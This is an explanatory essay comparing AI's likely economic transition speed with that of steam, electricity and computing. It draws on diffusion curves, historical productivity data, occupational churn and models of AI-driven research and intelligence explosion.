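# Will AI Change Society Faster Than Earlier Technologies Did?

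## What does it mean to say that AI will change society faster?

Steam power, electricity and computers each took decades to change how people live and work. Economists and AI researchers now disagree about whether artificial intelligence will take as long. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 of them, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published "We Must Act Now: A Statement on AI's Transformation of the Economy", a short text warning that AI might take less time. According to the press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), four economists organised the statement: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do.

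The statement is four sentences long, and Axios printed it in full in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and over a "vastly shorter time frame". They say it could bring large-scale job displacement as well as major gains in living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand the economics and to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

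Everything in the text except that call to action is qualified by "may" or "could". The ten years refer to how powerful AI becomes, and the signatories give no number for the economic transformation. CTech therefore went further than the text when it reported a change "over years rather than decades".

That sharper contrast matches Korinek's remark in the press release that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas "AI may give us only a few years". Korinek was then on leave, working as head of Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic, which sells the Claude AI models, according to *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). *Transformative AI* (Korinek, 2026), his slides for a Bank of England keynote that June, presented the views as his own. The slides listed "production and diffusion lags"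 among the temporary barriers that would keep some work in human hands, and much of the dispute is about how temporary those barriers are.

Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed the statement. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *We are driving in the fog* that they ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios attributed this breadth to the organisers keeping the text "tight and vague", which seems right. Daron Acemoglu of MIT signed while still doubting that AI will move as fast as its boosters claim, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see where AI is taking*. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution rejected the whole idea of steering AI because he thought policymakers would be acting before they knew what they were doing, though he too accepted that AI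 might have big effects. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many economists take the possibility of a fast transformation seriously, but not that they expect one.

### Four speeds

Korinek's comparison treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, argue that AI fits this definition and cite an estimate that large language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of US workers. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) largely agrees and adds that AI is probably also a new method of invention. If they are right, AI should be compared with steam, electricity and computing rather than with how quickly people adopted popular gadgets.

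The claim that AI will change society faster can refer to the speed of at least four different things, and people on both sides of the debate switch between them.

Invention is the creation of a new method or capability, before it becomes a widely used product. In AI it has been very quick. According to Korinek's slides, the computing power used to train the leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, and the algorithms have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. These figures measure what goes into the models, so they give only a rough indication of how useful the results are.

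Invention is followed by diffusion, the spread of a technology among people, firms and countries, including how heavily they use it. First use and heavy use can grow at very different speeds. In its December 2026 Economic Outlook, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported that 60 to 75% of adults in most OECD and G20 countries use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% use it for work every day. The figures come from a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026). The same article reports that, by the World Bank's count, about 40% of formal businesses in Nigeria had adopted AI by 2025, the same share as in the United States, though businesses in the two countries may not use it equally heavily.

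Small differences in what a survey asks produce very different estimates of AI use. A US survey that Esposito and Zhang cite found that 45% of employed adults used generative AI for their job by the second quarter of 2026. That survey counted any use, whereas the OECD's 10% counts daily use among all adults in many countries, so the two figures are compatible. In October 2025 the US Census Bureau found that 10% of employer businesses used AI to produce goods or services. A month later it began asking about AI in any business function, and the share was 17%. Hardly any of that increase can have come from businesses newly adopting AI.

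Faster change can also mean faster effects on work, output and institutions. Economists look for these effects in labour productivity (output per hour worked), in occupational churn (how much the shares of workers in different occupations change over a period) and in slower changes that are harder to count, such as how schools teach or what courts allow. The OECD estimates that AI adoption so far has created the potential for an extra 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year of growth in multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital cannot explain. It says the economic data do not yet fully reflect these potential gains. One reason is that a firm can speed up a single task and still produce no more if another step is a bottleneck, meaning that it limits the whole process and nobody can speed it up much. Surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries for the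 OECD's *The employment impact of AI* do not point to widespread job displacement today.

In late 2026, the invention and first use of AI are fast, but heavy use is well behind and most of the effects are still to come. Electricity followed a similar pattern. Inventors had working electric motors in the late 1800s, but *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* recounts that the motors took about fifty years to transform factory production, partly because owners had to redesign their factories around them.

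Arvind Narayanan of Princeton bases his account of AI on gaps of this kind. In a July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he distinguishes capabilities, products, early adoption and adaptation, meaning the reorganisation of work around the technology. He argues that adaptation takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering, where workers took up AI early. He makes one large exception, for a break such as AI systems that improve themselves. Such systems are the route to what people call an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves very rapidly because it does the research that improves AI.

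In the same talk, Narayanan also says that AI is a transformative technology on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. He and Korinek therefore roughly agree on the size of the change, but they disagree about how long it will take, and specifically about whether the last stage can be sped up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, describes the same split. Those who expect slow diffusion argue that it should be measured by deep economic integration rather than user sign-ups. Those who expect fast diffusion reply that sufficiently capable AI systems, unlike steam engines, might learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. For now, rapid uptake with little effect on the wider economy is consistent with both views.

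### The S-shaped curve

Diffusion has a standard mathematical description. A few people take up a new technology, then a great many do so in quick succession, then the stragglers follow, and the total traces an S. The economist Zvi Griliches documented such curves in 1957 and the sociologist Everett Rogers in 1962. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here A(t) is the share of people or firms that have adopted the technology by year t, K is the ceiling (the share that will ever adopt it), and t₀ is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. The growth parameter r sets how steep the curve is. While adoption is still rare, the number of users grows by about 10.5% a year if r is 0.1 and by about 65% a year if r is 0.5.

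A common measure of speed is the time adoption takes to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Write s for A/K, the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted. Rearranging the formula gives

s / (1 − s) = e^(r(t − t₀))

The left-hand side is 1/9 at 10% and 9 at 90%, so it has to grow 81-fold. That takes (ln 81)/r years, or about 4.39/r, which is about 44 years when r = 0.1 and about 9 years when r = 0.5.

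"Faster" can mean compression, in which the same amount of change happens in fewer years. On a logistic curve, compression corresponds to a larger growth rate, r. If r is five times as large, the same climb takes a fifth of the time. "We Must Act Now" raises the possibility that the change will be larger as well as quicker. A change twice as big in a fifth of the time would mean ten times as much change per year.

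Estimating r for a young technology is hard because nobody knows the ceiling yet. The US survey found 33% of employed adults using generative AI for their job in mid-2024 and 45% about two years later. If all workers will eventually use it, these figures imply an r of about 0.25, and use would take about 17 years to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. If use will level off at 60% of workers, they imply an r of about 0.45 and a climb of about 10 years. Assuming a lower ceiling makes diffusion look faster, even though fewer workers end up using the technology.

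This is a reason to be careful with the most striking results. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) fitted the Gompertz curve, a related S-shaped curve, to the adoption of several technologies and found the highest growth rate for language models. That supports the view that uptake has been unusually quick, but the data come from the early part of the curve, where the ceiling is least certain. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found 80% adoption at an elite college within two years of ChatGPT's release and contrasted this with the S-shaped curves of most technologies. This isn't evidence of a different kind of process, since a logistic curve with a large growth rate r looks much the same. But the paper's explanation for the fast adoption, that students already had the devices and the product was free, is persuasive.

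A large r for one kind of use does not imply a large r for another. Occasional use, daily use and the redesign of workplaces each follow their own curve, and occasional use can be near its ceiling while workplace redesign has barely begun.

### When does the clock start?

The transition time matters most in this debate. It is the number of years between a technology's first useful product and the bulk of its economic and social effects. (Economists who compare countries often use the adoption lag instead, which runs from a technology's invention to its arrival in a given country.) Measuring a transition time requires a starting date, and AI has several possible ones.

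| Start | Event | Years elapsed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop, which launched AI as a research field | 70 |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network that made a leap in image recognition | 14 |
| 2017 | The transformer, the design behind today's language models | 9 |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot with a mass public | 4 |

People can call AI one of the slowest or one of the fastest technologies of modern times without getting a fact wrong, depending on whether they start counting in 1956 or in November 2022.

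Esposito and Zhang compare technologies at the same stage of development. For each technology, they date a breakthrough, a first usable product and, where they can, a mass standard. For computing, these are the microprocessor in 1971, the first mass-market personal computers in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981. For AI, they choose AlexNet in 2012, OpenAI's text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Measured from the first usable product, AI has spread quickly at work but no faster than the internet did, reaching 45% of workers in seven years, about the time the internet took to reach a similar level.

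By contrast, the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) states that AI reached in two years the adoption rates that took the internet around five. Two years makes sense only if counting starts at about the release of ChatGPT, so the gap between these accounts depends largely on whether GPT-2 counts as a product. GPT-2 is a weak candidate because OpenAI released it in stages as a research model and few people outside the field ever used it, whereas a buyer in 1977 could take an Apple II home and plug it in. But ChatGPT was already a mass success, so starting there favors AI unless the other technologies are also dated from their first mass success. AI spread faster than the personal computer with either start date. Computer use at work took sixteen years from the first mass-market machines to reach about the same level, or twelve years from the IBM PC.

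By the definition above, the defensible starting dates for AI's transition time are between 2019 and 2022. Earlier dates mark stages in AI's invention. The end date is harder to set because most of AI's effects have not arrived. Until they do, the transition time can only be forecast, not measured, based on how earlier technologies behaved and on reasons to think AI will behave differently.

Two questions remain. Is AI's transition time likely to be much shorter than those of steam, electricity and computing? And are people's fears about AI really fears about speed? Acemoglu's comments show how easily fears about speed can be confused with other fears about AI. He told the New York Times that if AI did to white-collar work what robots did to factories, only faster, it would badly harm people's livelihoods. That worry would ease if the change took sixty years instead of six. But he also wrote,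 in defence of the statement, that the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect an agenda for "displacing humans from meaningful work", and a slower timetable would not address that concern.

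## How long did earlier technologies take to change society?

By the usual estimates, steam took about eighty years to reach its greatest effect on productivity, electricity about forty and computing about twenty. Each transition took roughly half as long as the one before, but three cases are too few to predict that the time will halve again, to about ten years for AI. The figure for computing also depends heavily on which date is used for its start.

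| Technology and country | First useful product | Common use | Largest effect on productivity | Years until that effect began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's engine, 1769 | Level with water power, 1830 | 1850–70 | 81 |
| Electricity, United States | Generating stations, 1881 | Half of factory power, 1919 | 1919–29 | 38 |
| Computing, United States | Mass-market personal computers, 1977 | Nearly half of workers, 1993 | 1996–2001 | 19 |

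### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam took about sixty years to match water as a source of power in Britain. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003) reported in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that British steam engines supplied 35,000 horsepower in 1800, compared with 120,000 from water. In about 1830, each supplied 160,000. By 1870 steam supplied about two million horsepower, but almost half of that was used in mining and cotton textiles, and farms and most services hardly relied on it.

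Water power was cheaper than steam for most users. Watt's engines ran at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. In a Lancashire cotton mill, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell after engineers learned to build reliable boilers for high-pressure steam, which cut the coal needed for a given amount of power by 60%. By 1870 one horsepower cost £8 a year.

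Crafts estimated what steam did for the British economy by growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. For engines that stayed in one place, the calculation is

contribution = s × g + c

Between 1850 and 1870, steam engines earned 1.2% of national income as capital, and steam power per worker grew 5.2% a year. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of 0.06 percentage points a year. Cheaper steam power saved a further 0.06% of GDP each year, which added another 0.06 points. Railways, which then ran entirely on steam, added 0.26. The total of 0.38 points a year was the most that steam ever contributed. Between 1800 and 1830, in the middle of the Industrial Revolution, it contributed 0.02.

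Crafts put the delay at about eighty years. The published version of the paper, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), put steam's peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The two figures are compatible, since steam's best period began 81 years after the patent and ended 101 years after it.

British society had changed a great deal by 1830, often with much hardship, but steam was not yet the main reason. Crafts notes that inventors originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for forms of power other than steam. So people who compare AI with "the Industrial Revolution" are comparing it with several technologies, and steam, the most famous of them, came late.

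### Electricity and the redesign of factories

New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to the History News Network, but electric lighting had reached only 3% of American homes by 1899, and only half of American factory capacity ran on electricity in the early 1920s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers had not yet made the economy more productive. His argument, which depends on how factories worked, is still the best-known case for expecting a slow transition.

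A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the factory's floors around the engine and braced the walls to hold up the shafts. They had to stop the whole plant to rearrange one department.

The first owners to install electric motors kept most of this arrangement. They used group drive, in which each motor turned one section of shafting and all the machines attached to it. The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts and belts, build lighter single-storey buildings and place the machines in the order that materials moved through the plant.

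David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, showed that owners had good reasons to wait. It did not pay to scrap a plant that still worked, and the price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially only from about 1914 to 1917. In the 1920s, when investment conditions were good, firms built new plants around unit drive. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Multifactor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year in the three decades before 1919 and by more than 5% a year in the decade after, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

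Electricity was only part of the reason American manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States. The First World War stopped them, and then Congress passed laws to keep most of them out. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher in real terms than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright attribute the surge to the new factories and the new labour market together. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, used one of their regressions to estimate that unit drive, which gave each machine its own electric motor, accounted for 2.4 percentage points of the 5.3% annual growth, or a little under half. If immigration had continued, the surge might have been smaller or later, so the forty-year delay may partly reflect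 American labour policy.

### Computers and the missing productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reported that American multifactor productivity grew by about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966, but only 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989.

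Some economists thought statisticians were failing to measure the gains, while others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers. David thought the gains would be large but take decades. To benefit from computers, firms needed new ways of organising work and workers with new skills, and governments needed new rules. While they worked these out, a good deal of money would go into experiments that failed.

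American labour productivity growth then rose from 1.5% a year in 1991–95 to 2.4% in 1996–2001, according to the estimates that Crafts used in 2003. The contribution of computing and communications equipment rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points a year, enough to account for the whole acceleration. About two-fifths of that rise came from better and cheaper production of the equipment, and the rest came from businesses using more of it.

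That is good evidence that computers eventually raised productivity, but weaker evidence for David's explanation. If firms had gained from redesigning their work, as factory owners did in the 1920s, multifactor productivity should have grown faster outside the computer industry. In 2001 Crafts reported that this part of growth had risen from 0.51% a year in 1974–95 to 1.13% in 1996–2000, but his revised estimates of 2003, which also covered the recession year of 2001, put it at only 0.47%. Studies of individual firms did find delayed gains from reorganisation, so David may well have been right about computers too, but the national figures support him much less clearly than they do for electricity.

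Crafts thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon. Even in 1974–90, when Solow made his remark, computing contributed 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly twice what steam contributed at its peak. Part of this gap exists because statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which nobody has done for steam engines. Crafts estimated that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points, so computing's contribution is still larger without it.

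The twenty-year figure for computing counts from 1977, when the first mass-market personal computers appeared. But businesses had been buying mainframes since the early 1950s, and counting from then, the revival took about 45 years to arrive, slightly longer than with electricity. By the same standard, steam's count would start in 1712, with Thomas Newcomen's engines for pumping water out of mines. The transitions then took about 140 years for steam, 40 for electricity and 45 for computing. Steam was the slowest on either count, but the evidence that computing was faster than electricity is weak, and so is the evidence for any trend that might be extended to AI.

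### New technologies arrive sooner

Other economists have looked for a trend across many technologies and countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), extends this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries. It reports an average lag of 41 years, with lags falling from 50 years (before 1950) to 15 years (after 2000).

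Both teams infer the adoption lag from how the use of a technology grows, with a model whose basic form is

y = a + bt + c ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of use in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The growth from the last term is c divided by that number, so it is fast just after arrival and slows later. If telephone use in a country is still growing quickly, telephones probably arrived there recently and the lag was long. If use is low and growing slowly, telephones probably arrived long ago and people don't use them much, which gives the country a low value of a.

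The estimates for individual technologies vary a great deal:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

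The 15-year figure in the headline fall from 50 to 15 years may describe all the technologies invented since 1950, whose simple average lag is about 17 years. Fink and colleagues cover only two technologies invented after 2000, the 3G and 4G mobile networks, and their average lags were 7 and 2 years. These newest cases are also the least like steam or electricity. The data on 3G and 4G count everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it, and a phone company can often add new equipment to masts it already owns. Solar power and electric cars, which needed factories, power grids and charging points, were slow.

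Recent technologies have also had less time to show long lags. The data on 4G end in 2023, so they can't include a lag of more than 14 years. But this can't explain the whole decline, because personal computers reached nearly every country in the sample within 19 years, even though enough time had passed to observe longer lags.

Much of the acceleration took place in poorer countries. Fink and colleagues estimate that the lag between invention and adoption falls by 1.22% in developing economies for each year later that a technology was invented, but by only 0.68% in advanced ones. Over a century, these rates would shorten the lag by about 70% in developing economies and by about half in advanced ones. Advanced economies already adopted new technologies early, so they had less room to speed up.

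A short adoption lag does not imply a short transition, because the lag excludes the years in which people learn to use a technology and reorganise their work. The United States had electric power almost as soon as anyone did, so its adoption lag was close to zero, but its factories did not get the main benefit until the 1920s. For chatbots, the lag has practically disappeared in other countries too. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of ChatGPT's traffic at launch but only about 25% a month later. This short lag is little help in predicting how long AI will take to change those countries.

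In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied 25 technologies and found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. They estimate that differences in how technologies spread account for about three-quarters of the growth since 1820 in the income gap between Western countries and the rest. The delay in arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century, and the difference in use mattered most in the twentieth.

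### The mix of jobs did not change faster

If technology has been changing society more and more quickly, people should have been moving between kinds of work more and more quickly too. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, checked this with American census data going back to 1880. They sorted jobs into 20 groups and measured how much each group's share of employment changed over a decade. Occupational churn is the sum of those changes, with gains and losses both counted as positive:

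churn = Σ |sᵢ(end) − sᵢ(start)|

Here sᵢ is the share of workers in group i. Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8% to 9.1% of employment, which added 1.7 percentage points to churn, and business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which added 1.4.

Deming and colleagues found that the labor market changed less from 1990 to 2017, when the internet and the smartphone arrived, than in any other period since 1880. It changed most from 1940 to 1970, when farm work's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, office work grew rapidly, and transport jobs fell from 15% of employment to 8% as cars replaced railways.

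The decline of farm work was the largest of these changes, and it was slow. More than 40% of American workers were farmers or farm labourers in 1880. That share fell by about 4 percentage points a decade until it reached 3% in 1970. Steam-powered threshing machines came into use in the 1860s, and tractors had become the main means of mechanising farms by the early 1920s, so workers kept leaving farming for half a century after the key machines were available.

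Robert Atkinson and John Wu had reached a similar conclusion in 2017 in *False Alarmism*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants governments to speed up innovation. They used individual occupations rather than 20 broad groups, went back to 1850, and measured churn as the total change divided by the number of jobs at the start of each decade. Churn was above 50% in the 1850s and 1860s, above 25% in every decade from the 1920s to the 1970s, and 14% in the 2000s. For 2010 to 2015 it was 6%, which they called a historic low.

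That last figure makes their case look stronger than it is. It covers five years rather than ten, and it uses the census's 1950 job categories, which inevitably miss some movement into newer occupations. When Atkinson and Wu used 2010 categories instead, churn was 46% in the 1960s, 18% in the 2000s and 10% in 2010–15. Doubling the 10% to cover a full decade gives about the same pace as in the 2000s. Their broader claim still holds, because both rates are less than half that of the 1960s. Two different methods agree on this, which is somewhat reassuring, but both studies draw on the same census records.

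One reason the mix of jobs now changes more slowly, even though technologies arrive sooner, is that farming used to be a uniquely large source of workers. By Atkinson and Wu's count, changes in farm work made up a third of all churn in the first decade of the 1900s and less than 3% since the 1970s. Farms came to employ too few people for any machine to move tens of millions of workers off them. But farming can't be the whole explanation, since churn was also high in the 1960s, when the United States added 885,000 janitors and 600,000 secondary-school teachers. Those increases had more to do with new offices and the baby boom than with any new machine.

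Another reason is that churn does not count changes within a job. An accountant who swapped a paper ledger for a spreadsheet in the 1980s was still an accountant in the census. Since computers changed how people did their jobs more than which jobs they had, churn probably understates their effect. It is still a good measure of how many people had to find a different kind of work, which is much of what people fear from AI.

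An occupation may last for decades after a machine can replace it entirely. Otis developed self-service lifts in the 1920s, but Atkinson and Wu found that the number of American lift operators kept growing until 1950, when it reached 114,473. The job took another forty years to almost disappear.

Deming and colleagues found that labor market churn was higher between 2010 and 2022 than in any period since the 1970s. Churn between 2010 and 2019 had been among the lowest on record, so nearly all of the increase came during the pandemic or just after it. They could not tell whether the increase would last or how much of it was due to technology. They expected any disruption from AI to unfold over many decades, as it had with earlier general-purpose technologies. History supports that as a starting assumption, but people had to install earlier machines, learn to use them and build around them,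 and some AI researchers expect AI to do part of that work itself.

### Changes that took only a few years

Some large changes have been much quicker, mostly because people already had the technology they needed.

American factories built about 2,000 military aircraft in 1939 and more than 90,000 in 1944. The assembly line and the electric motor were decades old by then, and the factories of the 1920s were probably easier to convert because managers could move machines without rebuilding the shafting. The government had almost unlimited demand and paid for many of the new plants. In 1942 it stopped the production of civilian cars, so manufacturers did not have to weigh a new product against a profitable old one. Workers also changed occupations quickly. Atkinson and Wu found that shrinking occupations lost a larger share of jobs in the 1940s than in any other decade since 1850. The number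 of household servants fell by 452,000, partly because war factories needed workers.

Smartphones spread quickly without any government order. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and about six years later more than half of American adults had a smartphone. They already had mobile phones, which they replaced every few years, and the networks were largely in place. Each buyer could also decide alone, whereas a factory owner had to rebuild the factory to get the full benefit of electricity. The effect on employment was quick but small. According to Atkinson and Wu, the United States had no jobs related to mobile apps in 2007 and 466,000 in 2012, or about a third of one percent of all jobs.

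Remote work is the clearest case of a workplace change that took weeks. In March 2020, millions of office workers began working from home, using laptops, broadband and video calls they already had. Before then, a firm that wanted to work remotely had to persuade its managers, staff and clients to change their habits, and most of them had little reason to. The pandemic made them all switch at the same time.

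## Could AI speed up invention itself?

People did the research that led to steam engines, electric motors and computers. AI can do research itself, which is the main reason to expect a shorter transition than in the past. If AI takes over much of the work of invention, new technologies could arrive faster in many fields at once, including AI.

Earlier machines also helped researchers, but only a little. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library and probably helped Xerox's own engineers design the next photocopier slightly faster. But it couldn't do any of the design work itself, so the effect died out almost at once.

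MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. If the century after 1925 had gone by at that speed, astronauts would have walked on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test would have followed the discovery of nuclear fission by about 200 days.

### How fast research effort is growing

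Human research effort has grown by about 4% a year, so it doubles roughly every 18 years. That growth will be hard to sustain, because the world's population is growing by only about 1% a year, and that rate is falling.

The amount of work that AI systems can do is growing much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens (pieces of words) with GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a better model cost about four cents for the same amount. The stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many copies of a model each year as the year before.

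MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as 600 times faster than the growth of human research effort, because a 25-fold increase in a year is growth of 2,400%, while human research effort grows 4% a year. Comparing doubling times is fairer. Human research effort doubles every 18 years and the number of AI copies doubles about every two and a half months, so AI's growth is still about 80 times as fast.

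Running more copies of an AI model speeds up research only if the model can do a researcher's job. Once it can, the effect grows very quickly. Suppose AI does 1% as much useful research as all human researchers combined. Hardly anyone would notice a change in the pace of invention. At 25-fold annual growth, AI would do a quarter as much research as today's human researchers after one year, and about six times as much after two. In the second year, total research effort would grow nearly sixfold, an increase that would take human researchers more than forty years at their usual rate of growth.

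### How much research a century of progress takes

Twice as much research does not produce twice as much progress. Economists usually describe the relationship with an equation based on the work of Charles Jones in the 1990s:

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about thirty times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. They set it at 2.4, based on estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so each time technology doubles, the same research effort produces only about a fifth as much growth.

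Technology can therefore grow at a steady rate only if research effort keeps rising. Call the growth rate of research effort n. On a steady path, the gain from extra research exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which gives

g = λ × n / β

When research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Technology's growth rate is proportional to that of research effort, so for technology to grow ten times as fast, at 12.5% a year, research effort would have to grow by 40% a year.

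The 4% is a rounded figure. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort grew 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite a roughly twentyfold increase in the effective number of researchers between 1930 and 2020, which is only 3.4% a year. For progress to be ten times faster, research effort would need to grow 43% a year on the higher figure and 34% on the lower one, so the rounding matters little.

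The speed-up also takes time to arrive. When research effort starts to grow by 40% a year, there are at first no more researchers than before, so technology still advances at its old rate. According to the equation, the pace of progress then follows a logistic curve, reaching about three times the old pace after five years, five times after seven and seven times after ten. The whole decade brings about 36 years' worth of progress at the old rate, well short of a century.

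To fit a century of progress into the first decade, research effort would have to jump about 21-fold at the start and then grow by 40% a year, a total increase of roughly 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that, without the initial jump, research effort would have to double about every year, a thousandfold increase over the decade. Their estimate is slightly too low, because annual doubling gives only about 80 years of progress when the equation is solved in continuous time.

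Their conservative scenario involves far more research than this. They assume that AI matches human researchers only after companies can no longer make training runs bigger, and that AI does not set off a feedback loop in its own development. Each year, models still become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running them doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold annually and about ten-million-fold over the decade. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of progress, so fitting a century of progress into a decade would not require an intelligence explosion.

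The efficiency gains assumed in this scenario may be too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that better algorithms have depended on ever larger training runs, so efficiency might improve more slowly once the runs stop growing. But even if efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year, AI research effort would still triple annually, and the equation would give about 160 years of progress in the decade. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend much on how fast AI grows.

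The result is much more sensitive to the equation. Economists fitted it to a period in which research effort grew by a few percent a year, and nobody knows whether it holds when effort grows ten-million-fold. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an alternative that the economist Phil Trammell suggested, in which every doubling of research effort adds a fixed amount to the pace of progress. The ten-million-fold increase then makes progress about 13 times as fast, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that with this version "the case no longer seems clear".

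They also assume at first that thinking can replace every other part of research. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the research effort needed by another factor of ten, to 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still easily provides. But more thinking doesn't make a slow experiment faster. A trial that has to follow patients for three years will take at least that long, even with a million extra researchers.

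### When AI improves AI

An intelligence explosion would make all of this faster. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an explosion. His conclusion doesn't follow, because each improvement might be so much harder to find than the last that progress fades, even as the machines doing the research get better.

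Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what decides between the two outcomes for Forethought, a research organisation. They assume that AI does all the research on AI software and that the number of chips stays fixed. In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, and after another doubling they can run four. The outcome depends on how many papers each new doubling takes:

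| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, if they triple each time | Months taken | Papers needed, if they rise by half each time | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If the number of papers triples with each doubling, progress slows because every doubling takes longer than the last. If the number rises by only half, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months, but physical limits would end the process before then.

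Eth and Davidson measure the returns to software research with r, the number of times software doubles when the total research done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the equation for ideas, r equals λ divided by β. MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for the whole economy give an r of only about 0.3, so an explosion requires research to yield far more in software than in most fields.

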